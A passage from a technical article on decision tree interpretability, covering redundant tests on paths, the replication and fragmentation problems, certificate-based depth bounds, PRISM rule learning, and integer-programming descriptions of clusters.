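| 1 | 0 | 0 | centre: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | centre: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | centre: yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | centre: yes | 1 |

Both conditions are necessary, because the tree predicts 0 if X holds only one of these two squares and none of the other three. So the path explanation is that X holds both right-hand corners. It has two features, and the other three tests, 60 percent of the path, are redundant.

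The other paths to a predicted win simplify in the same way. Three of them, with four, four and three tests, reduce to both bottom corners, both top corners and both left-hand corners. The last is the single test of the centre. The tree therefore predicts a win if X holds the centre or both corners of any side. This takes 9 conditions, while the five paths have 17. (The rule describes the tree, which is right about 83 percent of games. X can hold the centre and lose.)

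The eight extra conditions keep the leaves from overlapping. If X holds all four corners but not the centre, the board fits four of the short descriptions, but the tree has to send it to one leaf. The choice of leaf does not affect the prediction, because all four descriptions belong to the same group. The short descriptions never overlap with those of the other group, because each of them guarantees its prediction. When the ten animals were separate groups, the ban on overlaps kept different groups apart, but here the extra conditions only separate leaves within the same group.

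### Measurements on public datasets

To find out how common redundant tests are, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool that looks for optimal trees. They limited its trees to a depth of 6, and found that deeper trees would mostly have had more redundancy, while shallower ones would not have been more accurate. The other program, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), builds trees step by step. It had no depth limit, but it pruned its trees. For every path, they checked whether the prediction depended on all the features.

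On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9 percent of those in the ITI trees had redundant features. These paths covered 20.1 and 37.7 percent of the feature space. The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | IAI: paths | IAI: redundant paths | IAI: share of space | ITI: paths | ITI: redundant paths | ITI: share of space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
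| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% | 255 | 75% | 91% |
| Bank | 57 | 5% | 12% | 734 | 69% | 64% |
| Car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 29 | 65% | 41% |
| Letter | 64 | 1% | 0% | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |
| Spect | 23 | 60% | 51% | 8 | 87% | 98% |

On Adult and Bank, the ITI trees were much larger than the IAI trees and had far more redundancy, but were slightly less accurate. On Letter, whose classes are the 26 letters of the alphabet, both programs produced trees with little redundancy. This is expected if redundancy requires leaves of the same class, because neighbouring leaves rarely share a class when there are so many.

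The share of feature space covers all possible inputs, many of which may never occur, so it doesn't measure how often a real user would get an explanation with redundant conditions. Redundancy per path was also modest in the shallow trees. On the IAI paths that had any, about a quarter of the features were redundant on average, or one or two out of six. Only a third of the paths were affected, so roughly a tenth of all conditions were redundant.

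The 2022 paper repeats these averages but mentions 67 datasets, so the averages probably come from the earlier runs. It adds results for deep ITI trees. One path in a tree for the dataset ann-thyroid had 40 tests, while its explanations had only 5 or 6 features. A 10-test path for another dataset had 39 different explanations, with 2 to 4 features each. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the savings, because path length is the number of tests, while explanation length is the number of features. On Adult, which has 12 features in the 2020 paper, the three paths listed in the later paper have 14 to 16 tests, so some features must be tested more than once. Merging repeated tests may account for part of the drop from 40 to 5 or 6.

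*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* also examines 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, some from the 1980s. All 24 have at least one redundant path, and in one tree with five paths, four are redundant. These trees are not a random sample, but most are tiny, with three to five leaves, and were chosen to show how readable trees are. Programs that minimise tree size also produce redundant paths. In the published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths are redundant. On the dataset monk2, GOSDT's tree has 9 paths and CART's has 16, but the redundant shares are similar, at 55 percent for GOSDT and 62 percent for CART. A penalty on the number of leaves makes the tree smaller, but the path to each remaining leaf still includes every test above it.

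Siala and colleagues made the most recent large measurement and found the same pattern with a more widely used program. They trained classification trees on datasets from the UCI repository with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and with IAI. They chose the depth for each dataset by cross-validation, up to 9 for scikit-learn and 7 for IAI. All 175 scikit-learn trees that they could analyse within an hour had globally redundant conditions, which made up 33 percent of all conditions on average. Of 177 IAI trees, 135 had globally redundant conditions, which made up 10 percent of the conditions in those trees, close to the rough estimate from the 2020 figures. The analysis tests each condition individually, so the percentages may include conditions that one can't drop together.

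Regression trees predict numbers, and two leaves rarely predict exactly the same number. If global redundancy requires two leaves with the same prediction, these trees should have almost none. Siala and colleagues found no cases among the scikit-learn regression trees and only two among the 28 from IAI. In the classification trees, they found a moderate negative correlation between global redundancy and the number of classes.

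### Trees without redundant tests

In logic, a prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees a result but no longer does if you drop any of them. The term originally applied to yes-or-no features, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, use it for features of any type. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* proves that a tree has no redundancy if and only if each path is a prime implicant of the prediction at its leaf.

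This follows almost directly from the definitions. The leaves of such a tree can't overlap, and dropping any condition from a leaf's path must bring in points of another class. No tree can meet both requirements even for "x₁ or x₂". The function's prime implicants for the prediction 1 are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which overlap. A tree can use one of them as a path, but it has to restrict the other to the remaining points.

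Some functions do have trees with no redundant tests. One is "if x₁ is 1, the answer is x₂, otherwise it is x₃". Its natural tree has four paths of two tests each, and both tests are needed on every path. Another is 1 when the number of 1s among the features is even, and 0 otherwise. Changing any feature changes the answer, so every path has to test all of them. No test is redundant, but with ten features the tree has 1,024 paths of ten tests each.

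A rule from Hong and colleagues helps to explain why these trees are rare. Suppose one side of a test is a leaf for some class, and the same class has another leaf further down on the other side. The path to the lower leaf doesn't need that test, because a point that meets all the other conditions on the path will reach one of these two leaves and get the same prediction either way.

With two classes and yes-or-no features, this happens wherever a test has a leaf on one side and more tests on the other, provided that those tests lead to both classes. A tree of this kind without redundant tests must therefore have either two leaves or none directly below each test. Its leaves then come in pairs, so any such tree with an odd number of leaves has a redundant test. A tree with an even number of leaves can also have one, as the eight-leaf tic-tac-toe tree does.

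The 2022 paper concludes that trees without redundancy are extremely unlikely in practice. The 2025 results support this for scikit-learn trees, but the claim is too strong for optimal trees, since 42 of the 177 IAI trees, nearly a quarter, had no globally redundant condition.

### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* states in its abstract that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable", as long as interpretability means succinct explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition. The paper's measurements are good evidence that paths often aren't succinct, but a reader who means something else by interpretability can accept all of them and still reject the conclusion.

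Even under that condition, the argument depends on what "succinct" means. In these papers, an explanation is succinct if one can't remove anything from it, even if it is long. The reading tree's path of three conditions reduces to two, and most people would find either version easy to follow. One 23-test path in the 2022 paper has explanations of 11 or 12 features, which contain nothing redundant, but few people could keep them in mind. For shallow trees, the measurements show only that paths are often longer than necessary, while for deep trees they also suggest that paths are too long to understand.

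"Interpretable" can also mean that a person can apply the tree by hand. This is closer to the aim of *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, which limits the number of decision steps. Someone starting at the root of the reading tree has to know whether the post is a follow-up, because the next question depends on it. The test becomes redundant only when the person wants to justify the prediction afterwards.

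Redundant tests can cause problems even for someone who only applies the tree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a missing value can keep a tree from giving a prediction even when the value would not change that prediction. If nobody knows whether a short post by a known author is a follow-up, the tree stops at its second test, although both branches would lead to "reads". McTavish and colleagues accept the findings on redundancy and still regard trees as interpretable. They rewrite the tree as a logical formula whose individual explanations contain nothing redundant. A program can also remove redundant features directly, which took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree in the 2020 experiments.

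The 2022 paper argues for removing redundant conditions because, in medicine, they might distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it on readers. Some redundant conditions may also be worth keeping, because the definition of redundancy considers only the predicted class, while the leaves of a real tree usually contain a mixture of classes. Suppose the person in the reading example reads 95 percent of short posts in new threads but only 60 percent of short follow-ups by known authors. Both leaves predict "reads", so "follow-up" is redundant. But without it, the description covers posts from both leaves and hides that the prediction is much less reliable for follow-ups. Hong and colleagues therefore check how deleting a condition changes the share of correct cases before they remove it.

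## One group spread over many leaves

Any cut that passes through a group puts members on both sides, so the group needs at least two leaves, as rectangle A did in the pinwheel. With yes-or-no features, each extra pair of conditions in a group's shortest description can double the size of its tree.

### The same questions under several branches

Suppose the supermarket counts customers as regulars if they have a loyalty card and shop weekly, or if they order online and pay for a delivery subscription. Call these four yes-or-no features a, b, c and d. The group then has a description with four conditions:

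(a and b) or (c and d)

This is a rule set, an unordered list of rules in which satisfying any one rule is enough. Logicians call the form disjunctive normal form, or DNF. A tree for the same group has to begin with one of the four features, for example a:

```
a?
├─ yes: b?
│       ├─ yes: regular
│       └─ no:  c?
│               ├─ yes: d?
│               │       ├─ yes: regular
│               │       └─ no:  other
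│               └─ no:  other
└─ no:  c?
        ├─ yes: d?
        │       ├─ yes: regular
        │       └─ no:  other
        └─ no:  other
```

Whether a customer satisfies "c and d" doesn't depend on a, so these customers are on both sides of the first cut, and the tree has to test c and d twice. Three of its seven leaves are for the regulars, and the paths to them have 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 conditions. Removing the inherited tests on a and b would reduce the two longer paths to the same rule, "c and d", but the tree can't merge their leaves.

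Pagallo and Haussler (1990), in *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning*, call this the replication problem. Their example is "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄ and x₅)", whose smallest tree has nine leaves. That tree tests the shorter rule first and repeats the tests for the longer rule at both points where the shorter one can fail. Testing the longer rule first would require three copies of the shorter rule and ten leaves. When rules share features, some copies disappear, but Pagallo and Haussler say the pattern is still quite frequent.

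### Ten pairs of features

The example extends to k pairs of features, where a point belongs to the group if it has both features of at least one pair. The rule set has k rules and 2k conditions. The natural tree tests one pair after another. A pair can fail in two ways, because either its first feature or its second is missing, and the tree needs a copy of everything that follows in both places. If Lₖ is the number of leaves for k pairs, then

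Lₖ = 1 + 2Lₖ₋₁, with L₀ = 1, so Lₖ = 2^(k+1) − 1.

A cleverer tree can't avoid this growth. To see why, consider two kinds of points:

- A minimal true point has both features of one pair and no others. There are k of these, and removing either feature takes the point out of the group.
- A maximal false point lacks exactly one feature of every pair. There are 2^k of these, and adding any missing feature brings the point into the group.

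Two minimal true points can't share a leaf. If they did, the path to that leaf could test only features on which they agree, and they agree only on features that both lack. The point with no features would then reach the same leaf, although it is outside the group.

Two maximal false points can't share a leaf either. They differ in at least one pair, where one point has only the first feature and the other has only the second. The path to a shared leaf couldn't test either feature, so adding the missing feature to either point would give a point that reaches the same leaf but belongs to the group.

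A leaf of a correct tree can't contain both true and false points, so the tree has at least 2^k + k leaves. For ten pairs, the rules contain 20 conditions in total, while a correct tree has at least 1,034 leaves. Pagallo and Haussler use a more general version of the argument about false points to prove that, if no feature appears in more than one rule, any correct tree has at least as many leaves as the product of the rule lengths.

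A slightly longer argument shows that the natural tree is the smallest possible. Partway down a tree, some pairs are untouched, and some have one feature confirmed, so that the other would be enough by itself. Let L(k, j) be the fewest leaves for k untouched pairs and j half-confirmed ones. There are two useful kinds of test:

- Testing the missing half of a half-confirmed pair gives one leaf for "yes" and leaves L(k, j − 1) for "no".
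- Testing a feature of an untouched pair gives L(k − 1, j + 1) for "yes" and L(k − 1, j) for "no".

By induction, L(k, j) = 2^(k+1) − 1 + j. The first kind of test reaches this number, and the second gives 2^(k+1) − 1 + 2j, which is never smaller. When j = 0, the minimum is the size of the natural tree. Counting only the group's own leaves in the same way gives a minimum of 2^k − 1.

| Pairs (k) | Conditions as rules | Simple lower bound on leaves | Leaves in the smallest tree | Leaves for the group | Conditions on the group's paths |
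|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 7 | 29 |
| 5 | 10 | 37 | 63 | 31 | 209 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,034 | 2,047 | 1,023 | 14,337 |

(The last column is for the natural tree.)

A description with 14,337 conditions is too long to read, but the same tree is easy to apply. Its longest path has 20 tests, and a point chosen at random from the feature space needs fewer than six on average, because each pair takes an average of 1.5 tests and determines the classification a quarter of the time. Measures based on depth would therefore barely reflect the length of the description.

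### The cost of describing everyone else

The 2^k in the lower bound comes entirely from points outside the group. A point is outside if it lacks at least one feature of every pair, so a rule that guarantees this must specify a missing feature for each pair. That takes k conditions, and there are 2^k ways to choose them. Each maximal false point needs its own rule for the same reason that it needs its own leaf. With ten pairs, the points outside the group need 1,024 rules with ten conditions each, even if the rules can overlap.

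The rule set for the group is shorter because it leaves the outsiders as "everyone else". That is enough for someone who only wants to describe the regulars. But if the supermarket also had to give every rejected customer a reason, a rule set of this form would need the 1,024 rules as well, and comparing 20 conditions with 1,034 leaves would no longer be fair. The outsiders do have a short description, "in every pair, at least one feature is missing", but it is an "and" of "or" statements, and a path can only join conditions with "and".

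The group itself needs at least 1,023 leaves, in addition to those for the outsiders. Because leaves can't overlap, the last rule in the natural tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 512 ways the first nine rules can fail.

Both counts assume that the tree classifies every point in the feature space correctly. To fit a dataset of 500 customers, a tree never needs more than 500 leaves, however many pairs there are. Such a tree can fit the data perfectly and still miss most of the rule, so it may misclassify new customers.

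### Too few examples in each copy

Replication also makes the group harder to learn, because the algorithm must learn each copy of a subtree separately, using only the examples that reach it. Pagallo and Haussler describe this as fragmentation.

Suppose an algorithm builds the natural tree for ten pairs from 10,000 examples drawn evenly from the feature space. The tests for the last pair appear in 512 places. Only about 750 examples get past the first nine pairs, an average of about 1.5 for each copy, which is too few to discover that the last two features matter. Without the splits, the algorithm could learn that having both features of the last pair is enough from the roughly 2,500 examples that have them.

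Pagallo and Haussler tested this on artificial groups, some defined by short random rule sets, and compared a standard tree learner with methods that can use whole rules. GREEDY3 builds one rule for the group by adding conditions, sets aside the examples the rule covers, and starts again with all the others. The other method in the table, FRINGE, builds an ordinary tree, joins the last two tests before each of the group's leaves into a new feature, then rebuilds the tree with the new features available. For "(a and b) or (c and d)", the first tree would supply the features "a and b" and "c and d", and the next tree would need only two tests.

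| Target | Tree: error | Tree: tests | FRINGE: error | FRINGE: tests | GREEDY3: error | GREEDY3: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnf3 (random rules) | 7.4% | 45.4 | 0.3% | 6.1 | 0.6% | 5.8 |
| dnf4 (ten random rules) | 24.9% | 93.9 | 0.0% | 10.0 | 0.0% | 10.0 |
| Multiplexor, 11 features | 13.1% | 97.0 | 0.0% | 11.6 | 0.5% | 9.8 |
| Parity, 5 features | 36.5% | 324.2 | 22.1% | 120.7 | 45.8% | 106.0 |

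(In the multiplexor, three features determine which of eight others gives the answer. In parity, the answer depends on whether the number of features present is even. All figures are averages over ten runs.)

On dnf4, which has ten rules, the tree learner used more than 90 tests and still got a quarter of new cases wrong. FRINGE recovered all ten rules exactly with ten tests, but each of those tests is a whole rule, so it takes longer to evaluate than an ordinary test.

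This explanation does not cover parity. A perfect tree for five features needs only 31 tests, but no single feature by itself gives any information about the answer, so all three methods had trouble finding the right five among 27 irrelevant ones. In *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, Pagallo also reports poor results for both trees and FRINGE on the majority function, which is 1 when more than half of 11 features are present. This function has no short rule set for FRINGE to find. The large gains were for groups that do have short rules, as most of the test groups did.

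Rule learners only partly avoid fragmentation. Domingos (1997), in *A Unified Approach to Concept Learning*, points out that methods that set aside covered examples also break up the training data as they proceed, and that rules covering few examples have high error rates. The learner has fewer examples for later rules because it has set aside those covered by earlier ones, but it keeps the remaining examples in one set.

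### When both sides have short explanations

In the example with pairs, describing the outsiders took exponentially many rules. Complexity theorists have used certificates to study whether trees stay small when points inside and outside the group are both easy to explain. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, define a certificate as an assignment of values to some of the features that fixes the answer, whatever the values of the others. A path explanation also fixes the answer, but it has to come from a path in a particular tree, while a certificate depends only on the group.

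For each point, take the smallest certificate that agrees with it. Let C₁ be the size of the largest of these for points in the group, and C₀ the size of the largest for points outside. For the earlier group of points with at least one of m features, C₁ is 1 and C₀ is m, because proving that a point is outside means checking every feature. The following theorem relates these numbers to the depth of the best tree:

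smallest possible depth ≤ C₁ × C₀

The proof gives a procedure for asking about a point's features. In each round, we choose a certificate for membership that is consistent with the answers so far and ask about all of its features that are still unknown. If the answers match the certificate, the point is in the group. If they don't, we start another round. When no consistent certificate is left, the point is outside the group.

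Each round takes at most C₁ questions, so we only need to show that C₀ rounds are enough. A certificate for membership and a certificate for non-membership must disagree on some feature, since otherwise a point could match both. Now consider any outside point that is still consistent with all the answers. Its certificate disagrees with the one chosen in each round on a feature that was unknown before that round, so every round reveals at least one new feature of the outside point's certificate. After C₀ rounds, either the whole certificate is known, which proves that the point is outside, or no outside point is consistent with the answers, which proves that the point is inside.

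So if both sides have short certificates, no path has to be very long, but paths can still be much longer than the certificates. Suppose a hospital has m shifts to fill and m nurses, and each feature records whether a particular nurse is available for a particular shift. A rota is workable if every shift has at least one available nurse. This condition is an "and" of m "or" statements, each with m features.

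To prove that a rota with m shifts and m nurses is workable, one can name an available nurse for each shift, which takes m facts. To prove that it isn't, one can name a shift and show that none of the m nurses is available, which also takes m facts. But any correct tree has a path that tests all m² features. On this path, the answer to every question is "no", except for the last question about each shift, where it is "yes". Every shift stays undecided until its last question, so the outcome depends on the final answer. With ten shifts and ten nurses, a tree can need 100 questions to reach a verdict that ten facts are enough to justify.

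The theorem allows at most m × m questions, so no example with certificates of these sizes could require more. Buhrman and de Wolf use the same function to show a similar gap between certificate size and the degree of the polynomial that computes the function.

These results concern the length of one path, but someone who reads the tree as a description also cares about the number of leaves. The hospital example is of little use for studying that number, because only the unworkable rotas have a short list of rules. Ten rules with ten conditions each cover all of them, while the workable rotas need ten billion rules, one for each way of choosing a nurse for every shift.

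Jukna, Razborov and Savicky (1999), in *On P versus NP∩co-NP for decision trees and read-once branching programs*, consider groups where both the group and its complement have short rule sets. Let N be the total number of rules in the shortest set for each, and n the number of features. Earlier work had shown that a tree of size exp(O(log n · log² N)) always exists. Jukna and colleagues prove that this can't be improved to a fixed power of N by constructing groups whose trees need at least exp(Ω(log² N)) leaves. This bound is N raised to a power that grows with log N, so it eventually exceeds every fixed power of N.

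Nesting the supermarket example inside itself produces this kind of growth. The expression "(a and b) or (c and d)" has four features. Replacing each one with a copy of the whole expression that uses four new features gives 16 features, and repeating the step gives 64.

| Features | Rules for the group | Rules for the complement | Conditions per rule | Leaves in the natural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
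| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 | 4 | 409 |
| 64 | 128 | 16,384 | 8 | about 2.5 billion |

With 64 features, eight conditions are enough to explain any point on either side, and 16,512 rules cover the entire feature space. The natural tree has about 150,000 times as many leaves. A better tree might have somewhat fewer, but the minimum still grows exponentially with the number of features, while the number of rules grows exponentially only with the square root of the number of features. Since the rules also cover both sides, describing the complement can't be the whole reason that trees are large. There are fewer rules than leaves because rules may overlap and don't have to come from successive cuts.

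### Questions that a user does not need to answer

Cendrowska (1987) used "(a and b) or (c and d)" in *PRISM* to argue against the tree learner ID3, three years before Pagallo and Haussler named the replication problem. In that version, each feature has three possible values and the tree has a branch for every value, so two rules with four conditions in total become five paths with 16.

Cendrowska's main concern was expert systems, programs that ask a user questions and then give advice. In such a program, a redundant test means an unnecessary question. The main example is a simplified table for fitting contact lenses. It has four features: age (young, pre-presbyopic or presbyopic), prescription (short-sighted or long-sighted), astigmatism (yes or no) and tear production (reduced or normal). Presbyopia is the loss of near focus with age. The table contains all 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations.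 The right choice is hard lenses in 4 cases, soft lenses in 5 and no lenses in 15.

ID3's tree tests tear production first. If it is reduced, the patient can't wear lenses, and the path ends. If it is normal, the tree goes on to test astigmatism, prescription and sometimes age. An optician would know within about 30 seconds, and at no cost, that a patient who is presbyopic, long-sighted and astigmatic can't wear lenses. The tree requires a tear test first, which takes time and costs money. Cendrowska adds that in a medical system the unnecessary test could involve surgery.

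Part of this problem comes from the order of the questions. If the tree tested tear production last, patients in 6 of the 24 combinations, including this patient, would not need that test. But patients with reduced tear production, who now need only one question, would have to answer others first. No order is best for every patient, because they all have to start with the same question.

Cendrowska traces the difficulty to the way ID3 chooses its tests, which is to pick the feature that most reduces the average uncertainty over all the branches. The uncertainty about the right lens, measured as entropy, is 1.33 bits at the start. Splitting on tear production lowers the average to 0.78 bits. But this average combines 0 bits for patients with reduced tear production and 1.56 bits for the others, so the uncertainty has risen for half the table. The test is excellent for recognising one class,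 but every path to the other classes has to include it too.

PRISM, Cendrowska's alternative, builds rules for one class at a time:

1. For each value of each feature, calculate what share of the cases with that value belong to the class.
2. Add the value with the highest share to the rule, and keep only the cases that have it.
3. Repeat until all the remaining cases belong to the class. The rule is then complete.
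4. Remove the cases that the rule covers from the table, and build another rule from the rest, until no cases of the class are left.
5. Restore the full table and go on to the next class.

For hard lenses, astigmatism and normal tear production start with the highest share of hard-lens cases, 4 out of 12 each, and PRISM picks astigmatism. Among the 12 astigmatic cases, normal tear production has the highest share, 4 out of 6. Among those six, all three short-sighted patients and both young patients have hard lenses, and PRISM chooses "short-sighted" because it covers more cases. The first rule is "astigmatic, normal tear production, short-sighted". PRISM covers the one remaining hard-lens case with the rule "young, astigmatic, normal tear production". The two rules overlap, since a young, short-sighted patient can satisfy both.

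The complete set has nine rules, as many as the tree has leaves. One rule, which has no condition on tears, is that presbyopic, long-sighted, astigmatic patients can't wear lenses. Six of the rules are one condition shorter than the corresponding paths in the tree, so the rules have 25 conditions in total and the paths have 31. The table is now a public dataset, *Database for fitting contact lenses* (1990), whose documentation also states that nine rules cover it.

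The savings are much larger in a chess endgame with king and knight against king and rook. The task is to decide whether the side with the knight is lost within two half-moves. ID3's tree has 52 paths with 337 conditions, while PRISM has 15 rules with 48 conditions. Both classify all 647 positions in the training data correctly.

Very little of this saving can come from ignoring empty parts of the feature space, because the data include all but one of the 648 combinations the seven features allow, and the missing one is an illegal position. Nor does PRISM save by treating one class as "everything else", since it has nine rules for safe positions and six for lost ones. The saving must come mainly from letting rules overlap and leaving out tests that matter only to other cases. Coverage makes a difference only for the illegal position, which the tree classifies as safe but which satisfies none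 of PRISM's rules.

As in the supermarket example, the comparison depends on counting each path separately. A tree with 52 leaves has at most 51 tests, which is about the number of conditions in PRISM's rules. The contact-lens tree has six tests, while PRISM's rules for the same data have 25 conditions. PRISM's rules are easier to use one at a time, but together they don't take up less space than the tree.

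Both tables are also unusually complete. Cendrowska also tried PRISM on an artificial problem with four true rules, using only 40 of the 240 possible cases. It found one rule exactly, replaced another with two narrower ones, made a third too general and missed the fourth, which had no examples in the data. The third rule lost a condition because no case in the data contradicted the shorter version. This was an error for Cendrowska, who wanted rules that hold for new cases, but the shorter rule is acceptable if the aim is only to describe the 40 cases.

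*Knowledge aquisition for expert systems*, the thesis about PRISM, reports that with smaller training sets from the lens and chess problems, the program classified about as many cases correctly as ID3 and significantly fewer incorrectly. This is partly because a rule set can leave a case unclassified, whereas a tree would have to assign it a class anyway.

### Rule sets and trees for treatment effects

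The same comparison has come up again in research on who benefits from a medical treatment or a social programme, where there is also one group of interest, the people who should receive the treatment. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) describes such groups with rule sets and limits their complexity, defined as the total number of conditions.

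Chiu argues that rule sets can express more than trees of the same complexity. Any tree of depth L can be translated into at most 2^(L−1) rules with up to L conditions each, but not every rule set of that size can be translated back into a tree of depth L, because the rules read off a tree share tests. Matching the flexibility of a small rule set requires allowing deeper trees, many of which are hard to interpret.

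Chiu's example has two rules of three conditions each, "Z = 0, Y = 1 and X = 1" and "Z = 0, Y = 1 and W = 1". A tree for them needs depth four, but a depth limit of four also allows trees with eight rules of four conditions each, or 32 conditions instead of 6. The depth is right, but Chiu's tree is larger than necessary because it tests X first and then repeats the tests of Z and Y on both sides. Testing Z, Y, X and W in that order gives a chain with five leaves and no repeated tests, because the two rules share their first two conditions. Replication becomes serious when the rules share no conditions. For example, two rules of three conditions each on six different features need depth six, and the natural tree has 13 leaves.

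Chiu also applied the method to Job Corps, an American training programme for young people that the government evaluated in a randomised study. The analysis used 7,830 participants with complete data and estimated the programme's effect on weekly earnings three years later. The rule sets traded group size against average effect to different degrees. For comparison, a program called policytree produced one tree of depth two and one of depth four. Most results held up in the test data, and only the depth-two tree's result fell notably.

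This experiment is weak evidence about the two forms of description. The program policytree looks for the tree with the greatest total benefit and has no setting for trading group size against effect size, so rule sets may have offered a wider choice because of the different objective. A fair test would use the same objective and the same limit on conditions for both trees and rule sets.

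## Descriptions built only around the members

Lawless and Günlük come closer to a fair test of trees against member-only descriptions, because they give both the same finished clusters and score both with the same count. Their method builds a polyhedron around each cluster. A polyhedron is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is an "and" of conditions, like a path in a tree. If each condition uses one feature, the polyhedron is a box, which may be open on some sides. For example, "at least 8 visits" is a polyhedron with a single side.

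### Perfect polyhedra and short ones

A half-space consists of all points x that satisfy

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≤ b,

where the weights w and the threshold b define the cut. One way to describe clusters without errors is to use their convex hulls. The convex hull of a cluster is the smallest convex shape that contains all its members. This works as long as no hull contains a data point from another cluster.

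Lawless and Günlük state a stricter requirement, that the hulls must not intersect at all, but an explanation can be correct by their own definition without it. Suppose one cluster has the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and another has (0, −1) and (0, 1). The hulls are two line segments that cross at the origin. The description "y between −0.5 and 0.5" still fits the first cluster perfectly, and "x between −0.5 and 0.5" fits the second, because the area where the descriptions overlap contains no data.

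Perfect descriptions can be very long, though. The clusters in the experiment come from k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. The points nearer to one centre than to another form a half-space, so k − 1 half-spaces always describe a cluster perfectly, but each may use every feature. For a dataset of 178 wines with 13 features and two clusters, describing both clusters this way gives a complexity score of 2 × (13 + 1) = 28. The method of Lawless and Günlük explained all but two of the wines with a score of 6.

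Lawless and Günlük make two concessions to get such short descriptions. They allow the descriptions to get some data points wrong, up to an error budget α, and they restrict the half-spaces. Each half-space's weights must be whole numbers between −W and W, and at most β of them can be nonzero. They tested a one-feature version, with W = β = 1, and a three-feature version, with W = 10 and β = 3.

### The integer program

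An integer program finds the best whole-number values for a set of variables under linear constraints. Here, z(h, k) is 1 if the description of cluster k uses half-space h, and e(i) is 1 if the program gives up on data point i. With c(h) for the complexity score of half-space h, the program is:

minimise the sum of c(h) · z(h, k) over all half-spaces h and clusters k, subject to

1. e(i) + (number of half-spaces in cluster k's description that exclude i) ≥ 1, for every point i and every cluster k that i doesn't belong to
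2. (number of half-spaces in i's own cluster's description that exclude i) ≤ M · e(i), for every point i
3. the sum of all e(i) ≤ α

The first constraint requires each outsider to fail at least one condition, and the second keeps members in the description. M is a large constant, so the constraint has no effect once the program counts the point as an error. Replacing the sum at the top with a count of the features in use minimises the number of features instead.

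Every constraint on the shape of the descriptions refers to a data point, so an overlap between descriptions uses up one unit of the error budget for each point in it. Descriptions can overlap where there is no data without using any of the budget.

According to Lawless and Günlük, the version that minimises complexity splits into a separate problem for each cluster. Strictly, this holds only when α is 0, because otherwise the clusters share an error budget. With no errors allowed, each cluster poses a set cover problem: from the conditions that all members satisfy, choose the cheapest collection that excludes every outsider. For the supermarket's occasional customers, three of the candidates are:

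| Condition | Weekly customers excluded (of 2) | Daily customers excluded (of 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend under $50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fewer than 8 visits | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Fewer than 3 visits | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The path in the first supermarket tree uses the first two conditions and scores 4. The program would choose the third condition, which scores 2.

The path is also a valid solution to the program, but not the optimal one. The paths of any tree with one leaf per cluster are a valid solution too, since they are polyhedra that don't overlap. So if both methods are allowed the same errors, the best polyhedra can never score worse than the best tree. An experiment can only measure how much better they are and test whether a computer can find them.

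### Searching through too many half-spaces

The program needs a variable for every candidate half-space, and there are too many to list. One of the datasets, libras, records hand movements in Brazilian sign language with 90 features. In the three-feature version, there are about 940 million ways to choose exactly three of these features and weight them, even before choosing a threshold.

Lawless and Günlük use column generation, which starts with a small pool of half-spaces and adds others only when they are likely to help. The initial pool contains one-feature conditions with thresholds at the ten highest and ten lowest values of each feature in each cluster. The search then repeats these steps:

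1. Solve the program with the current pool, allowing fractions in place of 0 and 1, which makes it much easier.
2. Read off the "dual values" of the solution. They put a price on each outsider, which measures how much the need to exclude it adds to the total score, and a penalty on each member, which applies if a new half-space cuts it off.
3. For each cluster, look for a half-space whose own score is less than the prices of the outsiders it excludes, minus the penalties for the members it cuts off. This is a smaller integer program.
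4. Add any such half-space to the pool and start again.

When no such half-space exists, the solution with fractions is optimal. The last step is to solve the original program, without fractions, using only the half-spaces in the pool.

Suppose the pool for the occasional customers contains only "spend under $50" and "fewer than 8 visits". The description needs both, so it scores 4. The prices of the two weekly customers add up to 2, the score added by excluding them, and the same is true of the three daily customers. "Fewer than 3 visits" would exclude all five. Its score of 2 is less than their total price of 4, so it joins the pool, and the description's score falls to 2. The five prices now add up to 2. No half-space scores less than 2, so no further candidate can improve the description, and the search ends.

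The result isn't guaranteed to be the best possible, even without a time limit, because the best whole-number solution may need a half-space that was never added while solving the version that allows fractions.

For datasets with more than 4,000 points, the method also merges nearby members of a cluster into small groups and treats the box around each group as a single item. This can overstate the errors. For example, if a group consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0), both points satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, but the corner (1, 1) of their box doesn't, so the whole group counts as wrong. In tests on artificial data with 10,000 points, grouping still led to fewer errors than the usual shortcut, a random sample of the same size.

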